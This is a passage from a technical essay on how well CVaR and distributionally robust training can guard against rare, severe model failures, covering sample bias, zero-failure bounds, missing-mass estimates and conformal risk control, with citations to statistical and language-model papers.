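The highest training loss can be a very poor estimate of the true CVaR. Suppose that a model's loss exceeds x with probability x⁻², for every x from 1 upwards. The loss then exceeds 10 with probability 1 in 100, and 1,000 with probability 1 in a million. The worst fraction α of losses are those above 1/√α. The average loss above any threshold is twice that threshold, so the true CVaR is 2/√α.

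The expected maximum of a random sample of 1,000 losses is close to √(1,000π), or about 56. The table compares the true CVaR with the average CVaR over many such samples.

| Tail level α | αn | True CVaR | Average CVaR of a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 63 | 56 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 200 | 56 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 56 |

The sample value stays close to the true one until αn falls to 1, then stops rising. At α = 10⁻⁶ it is too low by a factor of about 36. The close agreement at α = 0.001 holds only on average. Half the samples have a maximum below 38, and the middle 90 per cent of maxima range from about 18 to 140. About one sample in 4,000 has a maximum of at least 2,000.

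Such errors can lead training to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model has a loss of 50 on one input in a hundred and a loss of 1 on all others. Its true CVaR at α = 10⁻⁶ is 50. Almost every sample of 1,000 includes at least one of the high-loss inputs, so its maximum training loss is almost always 50. The first model has a lower maximum in about 67 per cent of samples. In those samples, CVaR training at α = 10⁻⁶ would select the first model, although its true CVaR is 40 times as high.

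### How the error grows as αn shrinks

Published results describe this error more generally. For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the average CVaR of a random sample is never above the true CVaR. The shortfall is at most a constant times

B × min(1, 1/√(αn)).

When αn is at most 1, this bound is a constant times B. Losses cannot exceed B, so the bound gives no useful assurance about the estimate.

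The bound cannot be improved, apart from constants, for losses that take only two values. If a model has a loss of B on a fraction α of inputs and 0 on the rest, its true CVaR is B. In large samples, the sample CVaR is on average about 4 per cent too low when αn = 100, 37 per cent too low when αn = 1 and 99 per cent too low when αn = 0.01.

Levy and colleagues also prove a better bound, proportional to 1/n whatever the value of α. It requires the losses to rise smoothly from the best input to the worst. This condition is plausible for many everyday errors, but a rare catastrophe whose loss is far above all others violates it.

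A better optimisation algorithm would not remove the difficulty. Levy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(αε²) to come within ε of the lowest CVaR. Moving from α = 0.01 to α = 10⁻⁶ therefore requires 10,000 times as many samples for the same accuracy. Their proof uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart but call for different decisions. It holds even if each sample reveals the loss for every choice of parameters, so the difficulty comes from a lack of information about the distribution.

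Deo and Murthy likewise find that the required sample size grows in proportion to one over the tail fraction. They cite a study by Caccioli, Kondor and Papp of a 100-stock portfolio, in which an investor would need about 14 years of observations to get within 10 per cent of the optimal portfolio's CVaR, even at a tail fraction of 1/40. Deo and Murthy's large-sample results assume that losses have finite variance, which the losses in the table above do not.

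The relevant sample can also be much smaller than the total amount of data. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown costs. Each option has its own sample, which grows only when the agent chooses that option. Troop and colleagues list 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 as typical tail fractions. At a tail fraction of 0.001, the usual estimate of an option's CVaR is its highest observed cost until the agent has chosen it 1,000 times. Their method instead extrapolates from the largest observed costs.

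All these rates concern the error for a fixed model, or the accuracy that an algorithm can reach in the worst case. Training adds a bias, because it selects parameters that have low losses on the training sample. For chi-square balls, Levy and colleagues cite a result by Duchi and Namkoong that covers every choice of parameters at once. It requires a sample size proportional to the number of parameters, so it offers little assurance for neural networks with more parameters than training examples.

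### Small batches within a large dataset

Each step of neural-network training usually processes a mini-batch, a small random selection of the training data. If an algorithm computes CVaR separately on each batch of b examples, the n in the weight cap is b, not the size of the dataset. Each batch contributes only its highest loss once α is at or below 1/b. With batches of 50, that threshold is 0.02, even if the dataset contains a million examples. If the software splits each batch across several processors and computes CVaR on each part, b is the size of a part.

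Averaging the batch maximums does not give the dataset maximum. Suppose that each step draws two of the five toy examples at random, with replacement. The loss of 10 is the batch maximum with probability 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36, and the average batch maximum is 4.96, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 on the full dataset is 10. Levy and colleagues' result that sample CVaR is too low on average implies that the average batch maximum cannot exceed the full dataset's CVaR at α = 1/b, where b is the batch size. In the toy case, this limit is 5.6. A developer who sets α to 0.0001 with batches of 50 is therefore minimising an average batch maximum that is no higher than the full dataset's CVaR at α = 0.02.

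This bias did little harm in Levy and colleagues' experiments with digits and photographs. Very small batches led to worse values of the full-dataset objective, but the difference was fairly small for almost every batch size above 10. It was also much smaller than the theoretical worst case, because the parameters that minimised the batch objective were close to those that minimised the full one. However, the models were linear classifiers on fixed features, and the comparison used the training objective, so the results do not show that either objective measures a one-in-a-million failure correctly.

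Levy and colleagues also tested an estimator that removes part of the bias. It usually draws small batches and occasionally a large one, then corrects its estimate using the difference between CVaR on a batch and on its two halves. On average, it gives the same gradient as the largest batch it may draw, so failures too rare for that batch to represent remain a problem. In their experiments, its higher variance made it slower than ordinary mini-batches.

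Using the same threshold t for all batches avoids the limit at 1/b. Each batch then contributes its excesses over t instead of a separately ranked tail, so the average over batches equals the threshold formula for the full dataset. This method is noisy when α is small, because most batches contain no loss above t and the occasional excess is multiplied by 1/α. Levy and colleagues give a bound for this method that grows as 1/α², compared with 1/α for their own best method.

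### Groups of responses from a language model

CVaR fine-tuning of language models can involve an even smaller sample. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model whose caution a user can adjust by choosing α. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. CVaR here is the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction α of responses. The training objective computes this separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring responses within each prompt, but no extra weight to prompts whose responses score worse than those to other prompts.

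If a method ranks k responses to one prompt, CVaR becomes the score of the worst response once α is at or below 1/k. Liu and colleagues sample 32 responses per prompt, with 8 prompts in each batch, and train at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Even the smallest of these values is well above 1/32 (about 0.031) and corresponds to 3.2 responses. The choice of α matters in this range. With an earlier method, Risk-Averse RLHF, a model trained at α = 0.1 scored 8.48 on the worst fifth of its responses in a safety test, while one trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.57.

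Their own training method uses a small neural network to predict the threshold from the prompt and α, instead of ranking responses within a group. The update depends on how far each response's score falls below that threshold. Because the network learns across prompts and training rounds, an α below 1/32 would not automatically reduce the objective to the worst response in each group, but it would still leave very few responses to learn from. At α = 0.01, about one response in a hundred should fall below a correct threshold, so about 73 per cent of groups of 32 would contain none.

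In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues sample 64 responses per prompt, rank them, and average the lowest α × 64, rounding that number up. At α = 0.2 this is 13 responses, but at α = 0.01, a value they mention from work on energy planning, it would be only the worst one.

The paper aims to prevent rare but severe harmful responses, but its tail levels are too high to test whether the method prevents very rare ones. In one test, a classifier scores each response by its probability of being toxic. A response scored 1 that occurs once in a thousand can change CVaR at α = 0.2 by at most 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The standard deviation of the model's score across five training runs was 0.039, so the test could not reliably detect whether training had removed such a response.

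### When the model fits every training example

Large neural networks can often fit their whole training set. If a model's losses on all n examples lie between 0 and 0.001, so does every weighted average of them, including the average loss, CVaR at any α, and the worst-case average over any divergence ball that contains only reweightings of the sample. Lowering α from 1 to 10⁻⁶ can then raise the objective by at most 0.001. Two models that fit the data this well are almost equally good by all these measures, even if one has a loss of 1,000 at position 24 and the other has a loss of 0 there.

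The gradient shrinks too. A common loss for classification is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its derivative with respect to the correct label's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is p − 1. This is −0.5 when p is 0.5 but −0.001 when p is 0.999. CVaR at a small α gives the worst example full weight, compared with 1/n in average-loss training, but an example that the model already classifies correctly with 99.9 per cent confidence usually still has little effect on the parameters. With a loss that can reach exactly zero, such as squared error, the gradient is zero once the model fits every example exactly.

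Levy and colleagues' classifiers did not reach this point, because their loss penalised parameter size. Such a penalty can still favour one well-fitting model over another, but that effect comes from the penalty, not from how the objective weights the examples.

Fine-tuning on new responses can run out of useful examples in a similar way. As training makes harmful responses less likely, fewer appear in the groups of 32. When a group contains none, its lowest-scoring response is acceptable, and that group's update mainly makes acceptable responses slightly better.

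## What does a sample without failures say about how common failures are?

The risk from an unseen failure depends on how probable it is and how much harm it would do. A sample without failures puts an upper limit on the probability, because a common failure would almost certainly have turned up, but it puts no limit on the harm.

### How often a sample misses a failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The model handles a random input without failing with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n independent inputs contains no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to exp(−np), so a failure that occurs once in n inputs on average is missing from about 37 per cent of samples of size n.

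| Sample size n | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.0295 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.00299 |
| 100,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.90 | 0.0000300 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.37 | 0.00000300 |

The middle columns give the probability that the sample contains no failure. The last column reverses the calculation, asking which values of p remain plausible after a sample without failures. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the answer for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They find the p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

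upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n because ln 20 is 2.996. If the true p were above this bound, fewer than 5 per cent of samples would be clean. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided that n is above 30.

The formula also gives the test size needed for a chosen bound. Carter and Woolson's example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, we can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent. We would need about three million test inputs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million.

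### From a clean test to a billion uses

A model that fails on one input in a million will show no failures in a test of 100,000 inputs about 90 per cent of the time. If people then use the model a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times. This is consistent with the test result, which gives an upper bound of 0.00003 on the failure rate and so allows for as many as 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Reducing that maximum to one failure would require a test of about three billion inputs, three times as many as in the deployment.

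The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If 200 of the 100,000 test inputs are in Icelandic, the bound for Icelandic inputs is about 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. Near-duplicate inputs provide less evidence than independent ones, and the bound holds only if someone would have recognised any failure that occurred.

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can also overstate how common failures are. Drug-safety guidance uses 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire when the bound is used in a later decision. Suppose an existing system fails once in 500 uses, a rate of 0.002, and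 a new one has had no failures in 1,000. Someone who treated the new system's bound of 0.003 as its failure rate would keep the existing system, although the new one may well be better.

Winkler and co-authors prefer a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believed about p beforehand. They argue that the prior should include real knowledge about the problem, because priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting estimates. For example, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the expected number of failures in a billion uses is about 10,000 under the uniform prior and about 5,000 under the Jeffreys prior, both common neutral choices.

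### Why the training sample is not a clean test

The upper bound assumes that the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, which is not true of a model trained on that sample. A model that memorised its n training examples and failed on everything else would have no failures in the sample, yet its failure rate could be close to 1.

If training only chose among K models listed in advance, developers could still correct the bound. The probability that at least one model with a failure rate above p has a clean sample is at most K(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most K exp(−np). Setting this last expression to 0.05 gives a bound of ln(20K)/n on the failure rate. With a million candidate models and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.00017 instead of 0.00003. But neural networks have continuous parameters, so there is no short list of candidates, and developers generally need a separate test sample.

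### The same bound inside a likelihood ball

The likelihood ball, which can give weight to unseen inputs, permits at most 1 − exp(−r) of the probability mass outside the sample. At a radius of r = ln(20)/n this becomes

1 − exp(−ln(20)/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is exactly the 95 per cent upper bound on p.

The match arises because the ball limits how much less probable the observed sample can be under a distribution in the ball than under the empirical distribution. Owen (1988), in *Empirical likelihood ratio confidence intervals for a single functional*, used the ratio of these two probabilities, called a likelihood ratio, to construct confidence intervals. At a radius of ln(20)/n, the ratio must be at least 1/20. A distribution that places mass m outside the sample has a ratio of at most (1 − m)ⁿ, so the ball permits a mass m when (1 − m)ⁿ is at least 0.05, the same condition as before.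 With the five training examples of the toy case, the radius is about 0.60 and up to 45 per cent of the mass can lie outside the sample. If the domain includes position 24, the worst expected loss is then about 452.

The standard large-sample radius for a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for a mean, about 1.92/n, gives less protection. It allows unseen outcomes a total probability of about 1.92/n, but a failure with that probability is missing from about 15 per cent of samples. The large-sample theory holds the distribution fixed while n grows, so every failure eventually appears in the sample. With a constant radius r, a failure more probable than 1 − exp(−r) is missing with probability below exp(−rn). Kuhn and colleagues describe a corresponding result for expected losses, in which a likelihood ball of constant radius r gives the least conservative bound, for large n, whose error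 probability shrinks at the rate exp(−rn).

The match holds when inputs are divided into only two classes, failing and not failing, because the sample contains only one of them. It may not hold when the ball is defined over individual inputs. If a million prompts are equally likely, at least 99.9 per cent of the probability lies outside a sample of 1,000, but distributions in the ball of radius ln(20)/1,000 can place only 0.3 per cent there. The true distribution is therefore outside the ball, although 0.3 per cent is still a valid bound on the failure rate of a model fixed in advance.

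### How much of the distribution is unseen

The missing mass is the total probability of everything that did not appear in the sample. If a trained model handles every type of input in the sample and fails on every other type, its failure rate equals the missing mass.

In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimate, now called the Good–Turing estimate, of the probability that a new item is of a kind absent from the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines it as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If a developer sorts 1,000 prompts by topic and 50 topics appear once each, the estimate is 0.05, so about one new prompt in twenty should have an unseen topic.

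This works because any example in the sample can stand in for the next one. If we set one example aside, its topic is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when that topic appears once in the whole sample, so the estimate is the fraction of examples whose topic would be new to the rest of the sample. If topic x has probability pₓ, the expected estimate is the sum of pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all topics, while the expected missing mass is the sum of pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

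This argument assumes that the examples are independent and come from the distribution the model will face. It also requires inputs that can repeat. All five inputs in the toy case are different, so the estimate is 5/5 = 1, and it would be close to 1 for almost any collection of photographs or long prompts. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) avoids the need for exact repeats by counting an input as seen if it lies within a chosen distance of a training example. The estimate becomes the fraction of training examples with no other example within that distance. In the toy case it is 1 at a distance of 0.5 and 0 at a distance of 1, so the choice of distance can determine the estimate. An estimate of 0 still does not rule out position 24, because no training example lies near it.

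Even for items that repeat, the estimate is too coarse for very rare failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for a sample of n examples. The typical error can therefore be about 0.78/√n, or 0.0008 with a million examples. That is small compared with a missing mass of 0.05, but about 800 times a missing mass of one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without further assumptions, no estimator can keep its relative error small for every distribution, however large the sample.

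A large missing mass, meaning the total probability of topics absent from the sample, doesn't necessarily mean many failures, because a model may handle most unseen topics well. The Good–Turing estimate of this mass is calculated from how often items occur in the sample and doesn't use the model's losses.

### Two worlds with the same sample

Suppose a model never fails in one world, while in a second, otherwise identical world, each input has a small probability p of being replaced by one on which the model fails with loss L. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, none of the n inputs in a sample is replaced, and both worlds produce the same sample. Anything computed from the sample alone is then also the same, including the average loss, CVaR, a DRO objective and the parameters that training selects. The probability (1 − p)ⁿ does not depend on L, so a more severe failure is no easier to detect.

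In the toy case, suppose position 24 appears in the second world's data with probability p = 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 misses it about 99 per cent of the time. The true expected loss is 3.2 in the first world, while in the second it is about 3.21 if L is 1,000 and about 10,003 if L is a billion.

This matters when training chooses between models. Suppose a second model has a loss of 3.3 everywhere, including position 24. The first model is better in the first world, but the second model is better in the second world once pL is above about 0.1. A training method that chooses the first model in 95 per cent of samples from the first world also chooses it in at least 94 per cent of samples from the second, even if L is a billion. A method could always choose the second model, but that would raise the loss by 0.1 in the first world, and the sample cannot show whether the extra loss is worthwhile.

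If an upper bound on the expected loss, computed from the sample, is to be correct at least 95 per cent of the time in every possible world, it must be infinite in at least 95 per cent of samples from a world with no failures. Suppose a world has a failure with probability p = 10⁻⁶ and loss L = 2 × 10¹². The expected loss is then at least two million, yet 99.9 per cent of samples of size 1,000 miss the failure and look like samples from the failure-free world. If the bound were below a million in much more than 5 per cent of samples from the failure-free world, it would be wrong too often in the world with the failure. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, with a smaller p and a larger L.

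Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general version of this result. It applies to any family of distributions with finite means that includes every possible mean and all mixtures of its members. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the proof. For such a family, any test that rejects a hypothesis about the mean exactly 5 per cent of the time when it is true also rejects it only 5 per cent of the time when it is false. This holds even if the data determine when sampling stops. No function of the sample can reliably exceed the highest possible value either.

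The same problem applies to CVaR. CVaR is always at least as high as the expected loss, so a valid upper bound on CVaR would also bound the expected loss from above.

### What can separate the two worlds

The argument fails if something, such as a known maximum loss B, rules out worlds with an arbitrarily large L. With such a maximum, if a model fixed before testing has no failures on n test inputs, unseen failures contribute at most about 3B/n to its expected loss, with 95 per cent confidence. For B = 1,000 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.03. Unseen failures can contribute as much as B × min(1, 3/(αn)) to CVaR at tail level α, so when α is at most 3/n, the only guarantee is that CVaR is at most B, which was already known.

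The maximum loss has to reflect the actual harm. Scoring responses from 0 to 1 with a toxicity classifier caps the loss at 1, as the mathematics requires, but doesn't limit the damage. Two responses that both score 1 can differ enormously in the damage they do.

An assumption that links unseen inputs to seen ones can also limit L. If the loss in the toy case can change by at most 50 per unit of distance, the loss of 10 at position 4 implies a loss of at most 1,010 at position 24. Forecasts of failures from high risk scores instead assume a link between the scores that occurred and more extreme ones that did not. The sample can show that such an assumption is false near the training data, but not at position 24, where it matters most.

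Finally, the information can come from outside the sample. An engineer who runs the model at position 24 learns L without waiting for that input to turn up. Simulations, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and records of failures in similar systems can also help. So can the informative priors that Winkler and co-authors recommend, which can express knowledge about severity as well as frequency. Love and Bayraksan's list of power-planning scenarios is an example of such outside information.

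### Controlling CVaR without assuming a distribution

The two-worlds argument also applies to conformal methods, which use past losses to set a control, such as the strictness of a filter. Some recent ones are designed to limit CVaR without assuming anything about the shape of the loss distribution. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sets the control from a fixed collection of examples. Its guarantee requires that losses move in one direction as the control changes, and that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent samples from either of the two worlds are exchangeable, so meeting this condition does not show whether there is an unseen failure. Limiting the effect of such a failure still requires a maximum loss or a control setting that is safe whatever the input.

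In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a harder problem, in which losses arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. They say in the abstract that the method makes no assumptions about how the data arise, but their main theorem assumes that every loss lies within a known range. The method also needs a safe action that always brings the loss down to the minimum, which in their language-model experiment is to show no response.

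The experiment used responses that Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, had written to prompts likely to elicit toxic text. In each round, a filter rejects responses whose score from one toxicity classifier exceeds a threshold λ. The loss is the highest score that a second classifier, standing in for a human judge, gives to any remaining response. The method also keeps a running threshold c, which plays the same role as t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. After each round it computes

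c + max(loss − c, 0)/α

and compares the result with the target. It makes the filter stricter if the result is above the target and more permissive if it is below.

Each round's filter therefore depends only on earlier losses, so it is the same in both worlds until the first failure has occurred. The main experiments used α = 0.15, a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05. Once c has settled near zero, each round with no toxicity raises λ by 0.005, and a response with a loss of 1, the worst possible, lowers it by about 0.33. A long run without failures thus makes the filter steadily more permissive, and about 66 rounds with no toxicity reverse the decrease from one such response.

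Under the guarantee, the CVaR of the actual losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of rounds. A single loss of 1 in 10,000 rounds adds at most 1/(0.15 × 10,000), or about 0.0007, to this CVaR. The target would still be met if 1.5 per cent of rounds had the maximum loss and the rest had none.

The constant grows quickly as α shrinks. For losses between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues' formulas guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 after roughly 35,000 rounds at α = 0.15, but only after about 690 million at α = 0.01. This bound grows in proportion to the range of the losses.

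In practice the method did much better than these figures suggest. Realised CVaR stayed close to the target even when the experimenters selected increasingly toxic responses over time, whereas a fixed filter set from the first 1,000 samples was far too strict. A second experiment divided money between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, and the method cut the share allocation most around crises such as that of 2008. But toxic responses and falling share prices recur, which gives the method many chances to adjust. Chen and colleagues also excluded the first 100 rounds from their results as a warm-up period. If a failure is catastrophic the first time it happens, the filter can prevent it only if it is already strict enough to reject that response.

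## Can reweighting seen examples still reduce unseen failures?

Reweighting the training examples could still help with unseen failures in two ways. The worst expected loss may be a valid upper bound on the true expected loss, which includes failures the sample missed. Training also changes parameters that determine the model's behaviour on every input, including those outside the sample.

### Bounding an average without containing the true distribution

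The usual statistical argument for DRO starts with an ambiguity set that contains the true distribution with 95 per cent probability. The worst expected loss over that set is then an upper bound on the true expected loss with at least that probability. When inputs vary continuously, this argument fails for a KL ball around the empirical distribution, because no such ball of finite radius contains a smooth true distribution. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call DRO justified this way "covering" DRO and contrast it with "empirical" DRO, which only tries to bound the expected loss.

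The expected loss is a single number, so it is easier to bound. Suppose the average loss is 3.2 in the sample and 3.3 under the true distribution. Shifting a little weight towards the higher losses raises the sample average to 3.3, even though the reweighted sample still puts all its probability on the same n points.

For a chi-square ball, the variance V of the sampled losses limits how far such shifts can raise the average. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a radius of ρ/n and f(t) = ½(t − 1)², so the limit √(r × V) becomes √(2ρV/n). They derive it from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Changing each weight in proportion to how far its loss lies from the average reaches the limit, unless this would make a weight negative. For large samples, therefore,

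worst expected loss ≈ average training loss + √(2ρV/n).

A KL ball of the same radius gives the same approximation, because t ln t and ½(t − 1)² have the same second derivative at t = 1.

With ρ = 1.92, the increase is 1.96 standard errors, so the worst expected loss is the upper end of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains each of the toy losses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 two hundred times. The average loss is 3.2 and the worst expected loss is about 3.42. The worst distribution is close to the empirical one, and it raises the weight of each loss of 10 by about 12 per cent and lowers the weight of each loss of 0 by about 6 per cent.

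*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) proves this approximation for every f-divergence whose f is smooth near 1, although it scales f so that ρ replaces 2ρ. For a fixed model, the proof requires the losses to have finite variance. To cover all parameters at once, it also requires that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set and that the loss not change too sharply as they vary. If one choice of parameters is uniquely best, the method also gives an interval that contains the lowest achievable expected loss with probability approaching 95 per cent as n grows. The model that training selects may have a higher expected loss than this minimum.

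Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains similar results with a likelihood ball restricted to the training examples. In one simulation, he estimated a retailer's expected cost from 30 observations of demand, which could take 20 values. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution about 95 per cent of the time gave an interval that contained the true cost in all 1,000 runs. With about an eighth of that radius, the interval still contained it in about 95 per cent of runs, so the larger ball made the interval wider than necessary. When demand varied continuously, the ball could not contain the true distribution, yet the interval contained the true cost in 91.9 per cent of runs with 20 observations and 94.4 per cent with 80.

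For a fixed decision, Lam requires the losses to have finite, nonzero variance. Covering all decisions at once requires a larger radius and a family of loss functions simple enough that the central limit theorem applies to all of them together. The losses must also vary by at least some minimum amount under every decision. Liu, Van Parys and Lam construct a case without enough of this structure, where the KL-based DRO bound fails to hold for all decisions at once with the required probability. They fix this by combining KL with a distance between inputs.

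### When every sampled loss is zero

The worst expected loss exceeds the sample average by an amount that depends on the variance, V, of the sampled losses. If all 1,000 losses in a sample are 0, then V is 0 and the worst expected loss is 0 at any radius, even if the sample missed some failures.

The upper bound can be too low even when Lam's conditions for a fixed decision hold. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000 with a loss of a million, and has no loss otherwise. Its expected loss is 100, and the variance is finite and above zero. But about 90 per cent of samples of 1,000 inputs contain no failure, and for those samples the bound is 0. With 10,000 inputs, the bound is too low in about 37 per cent of samples. With 100,000, where about ten failures are expected, it is still too low in about 7 per cent. The rate approaches the intended 2.5 per cent only as the expected number of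 failures grows further.

The large-sample theory can fail even when losses are not zero. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong tested their 95 per cent intervals in 1,250 simulated runs for each sample size. With normally distributed data, the interval for the lowest achievable CVaR contained the true value in 94.6 per cent of runs at n = 1,000. With heavy-tailed data, it did so in 53 per cent at n = 1,000, 67 per cent at n = 10,000 and 94 per cent at n = 100,000. Intervals based on an ordinary normal approximation contained the true value in 98 per cent of the heavy-tailed runs at n = 1,000.

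Duchi and Namkoong also give a bound that is valid for finite samples, but it requires knowing the range M of the losses. It adds 11Mρ/(3n) to the worst expected loss. For a single model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, 95 per cent confidence requires ρ to be about 46. If all 1,000 sampled losses are 0, the worst expected loss is 0 and the added term is about 0.17, so the bound is about 0.17. This is much weaker than the bound of 0.003 that follows directly from testing 1,000 inputs without a failure. It is weaker still for a trained model, because ρ must then grow with the number of parameters. The added term is also the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model training selects.

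### How seen errors can change behaviour elsewhere

A training step that puts weights wᵢ on the examples moves the parameters by −η Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where η is the step size. For small steps, the loss at an unseen input z changes by about

−η Σᵢ wᵢ (∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓ(z)).

The dot product is positive if the same small change in the parameters would reduce both losses. Giving more weight to a seen error then reduces the loss at z, but increases it if the dot product is negative.

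For example, suppose a model predicts θx for an input x and its loss is the squared error. Of 100 training examples, 90 have x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, and ten have x = 2 and a correct answer of 4. No value of θ fits both groups. Average-loss training gives θ of about 1.31. CVaR training at α = 0.2 gives more weight to the ten harder examples and reaches θ = 5/3, where both groups have the same loss per example.

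On the unseen input x = 3, the model trained without CVaR answers about 3.9 and the CVaR model answers 5. If the pattern continues and the correct answer is 9, CVaR training reduces the squared error from about 25.8 to 16. It helps because θ was too low for both the harder training examples and the unseen input. But if a separate rule makes the correct answer 0, CVaR training raises the squared error from about 15.4 to 25. The training examples are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether reweighting will help.

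Reweighting can also have no effect on a model's response to a separate trigger. Suppose the model outputs θx + φs, where s is 1 when a certain phrase appears in the input and 0 otherwise. If the phrase never appears in training, the gradient with respect to φ is zero on every example, so no reweighting can change φ. Few parameters in a neural network are this separate, so reweighting would usually change how the network responds to the phrase, but there is no reason to expect an improvement.

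Reweighting is most likely to reduce unseen failures that have the same cause as errors in the sample. If a driving system brakes slightly late in light rain because it overestimates tyre grip, giving those examples more weight may also improve its braking in heavy rain. The extra weight would probably not help with a failure that occurs only when a particular sticker covers a road sign.

Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which chi-square training does better on new data than average-loss training. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that equals 0 with probability 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and is otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1. The median is 0, but average-loss training chooses 1 or −1 if more than half the sample has that value. They measure loss relative to that of the estimate 0, so 0 always has zero loss, while the losses of 1 and −1 vary widely. The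 variance term in chi-square training therefore favours 0. With a million observations, their bound on the excess expected loss of chi-square training is about 0.0006, with probability close to 1. Average-loss training has an excess of at least 0.001 with probability at least about 0.09.

The gain comes from handling values already in the sample, not from anticipating new ones. Duchi and Namkoong also report better results on rare classes and slightly worse results on common ones in their classification experiments.

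### When different weights lead to the same model

Reweighting may have no lasting effect, even on seen errors, if the model can fit every example. In a linear model trained with squared error from parameters of zero, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so the parameters are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. At most one such sum fits all the examples exactly, so training that reaches an exact fit ends at the same parameters whatever weights the examples are given. If two sums fit exactly, their difference would also be a weighted sum of the training inputs, but its dot product with each input would be zero, so the difference must be zero.

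Any reweighted training that reaches zero loss on every example therefore ends with the same parameters as average-loss training, so the two models give the same answer on every unseen input. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) makes the broader claim in its title, where ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, and its proofs include weights that change during training. Stopping early or penalising large parameters can let the example weights still affect the trained model, because it then keeps some error on the training examples.

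Reweighting can also produce the same classifier as ordinary training even when the model does not fit the training examples exactly. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove three such results for f-divergence balls restricted to the centre's support.

Their simplest result concerns a loss of 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer. The worst distribution then moves weight from correct answers to errors, and the worst expected loss depends only on the overall error rate. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, using f(t) = (t − 1)², an error rate of e gives

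e + √(0.5 × e(1 − e)),

until this reaches 1. Error rates of 5 and 6 per cent give about 0.204 and 0.228. The model with fewer errors always has the lower value, so the robust objective ranks models exactly as the average does, except that models can tie once it reaches 1. A model whose 5 per cent of errors include fatal ones would beat a model whose 6 per cent are all harmless. A loss that rises with harm would avoid this problem, but only for harmful errors that appear in the sample.

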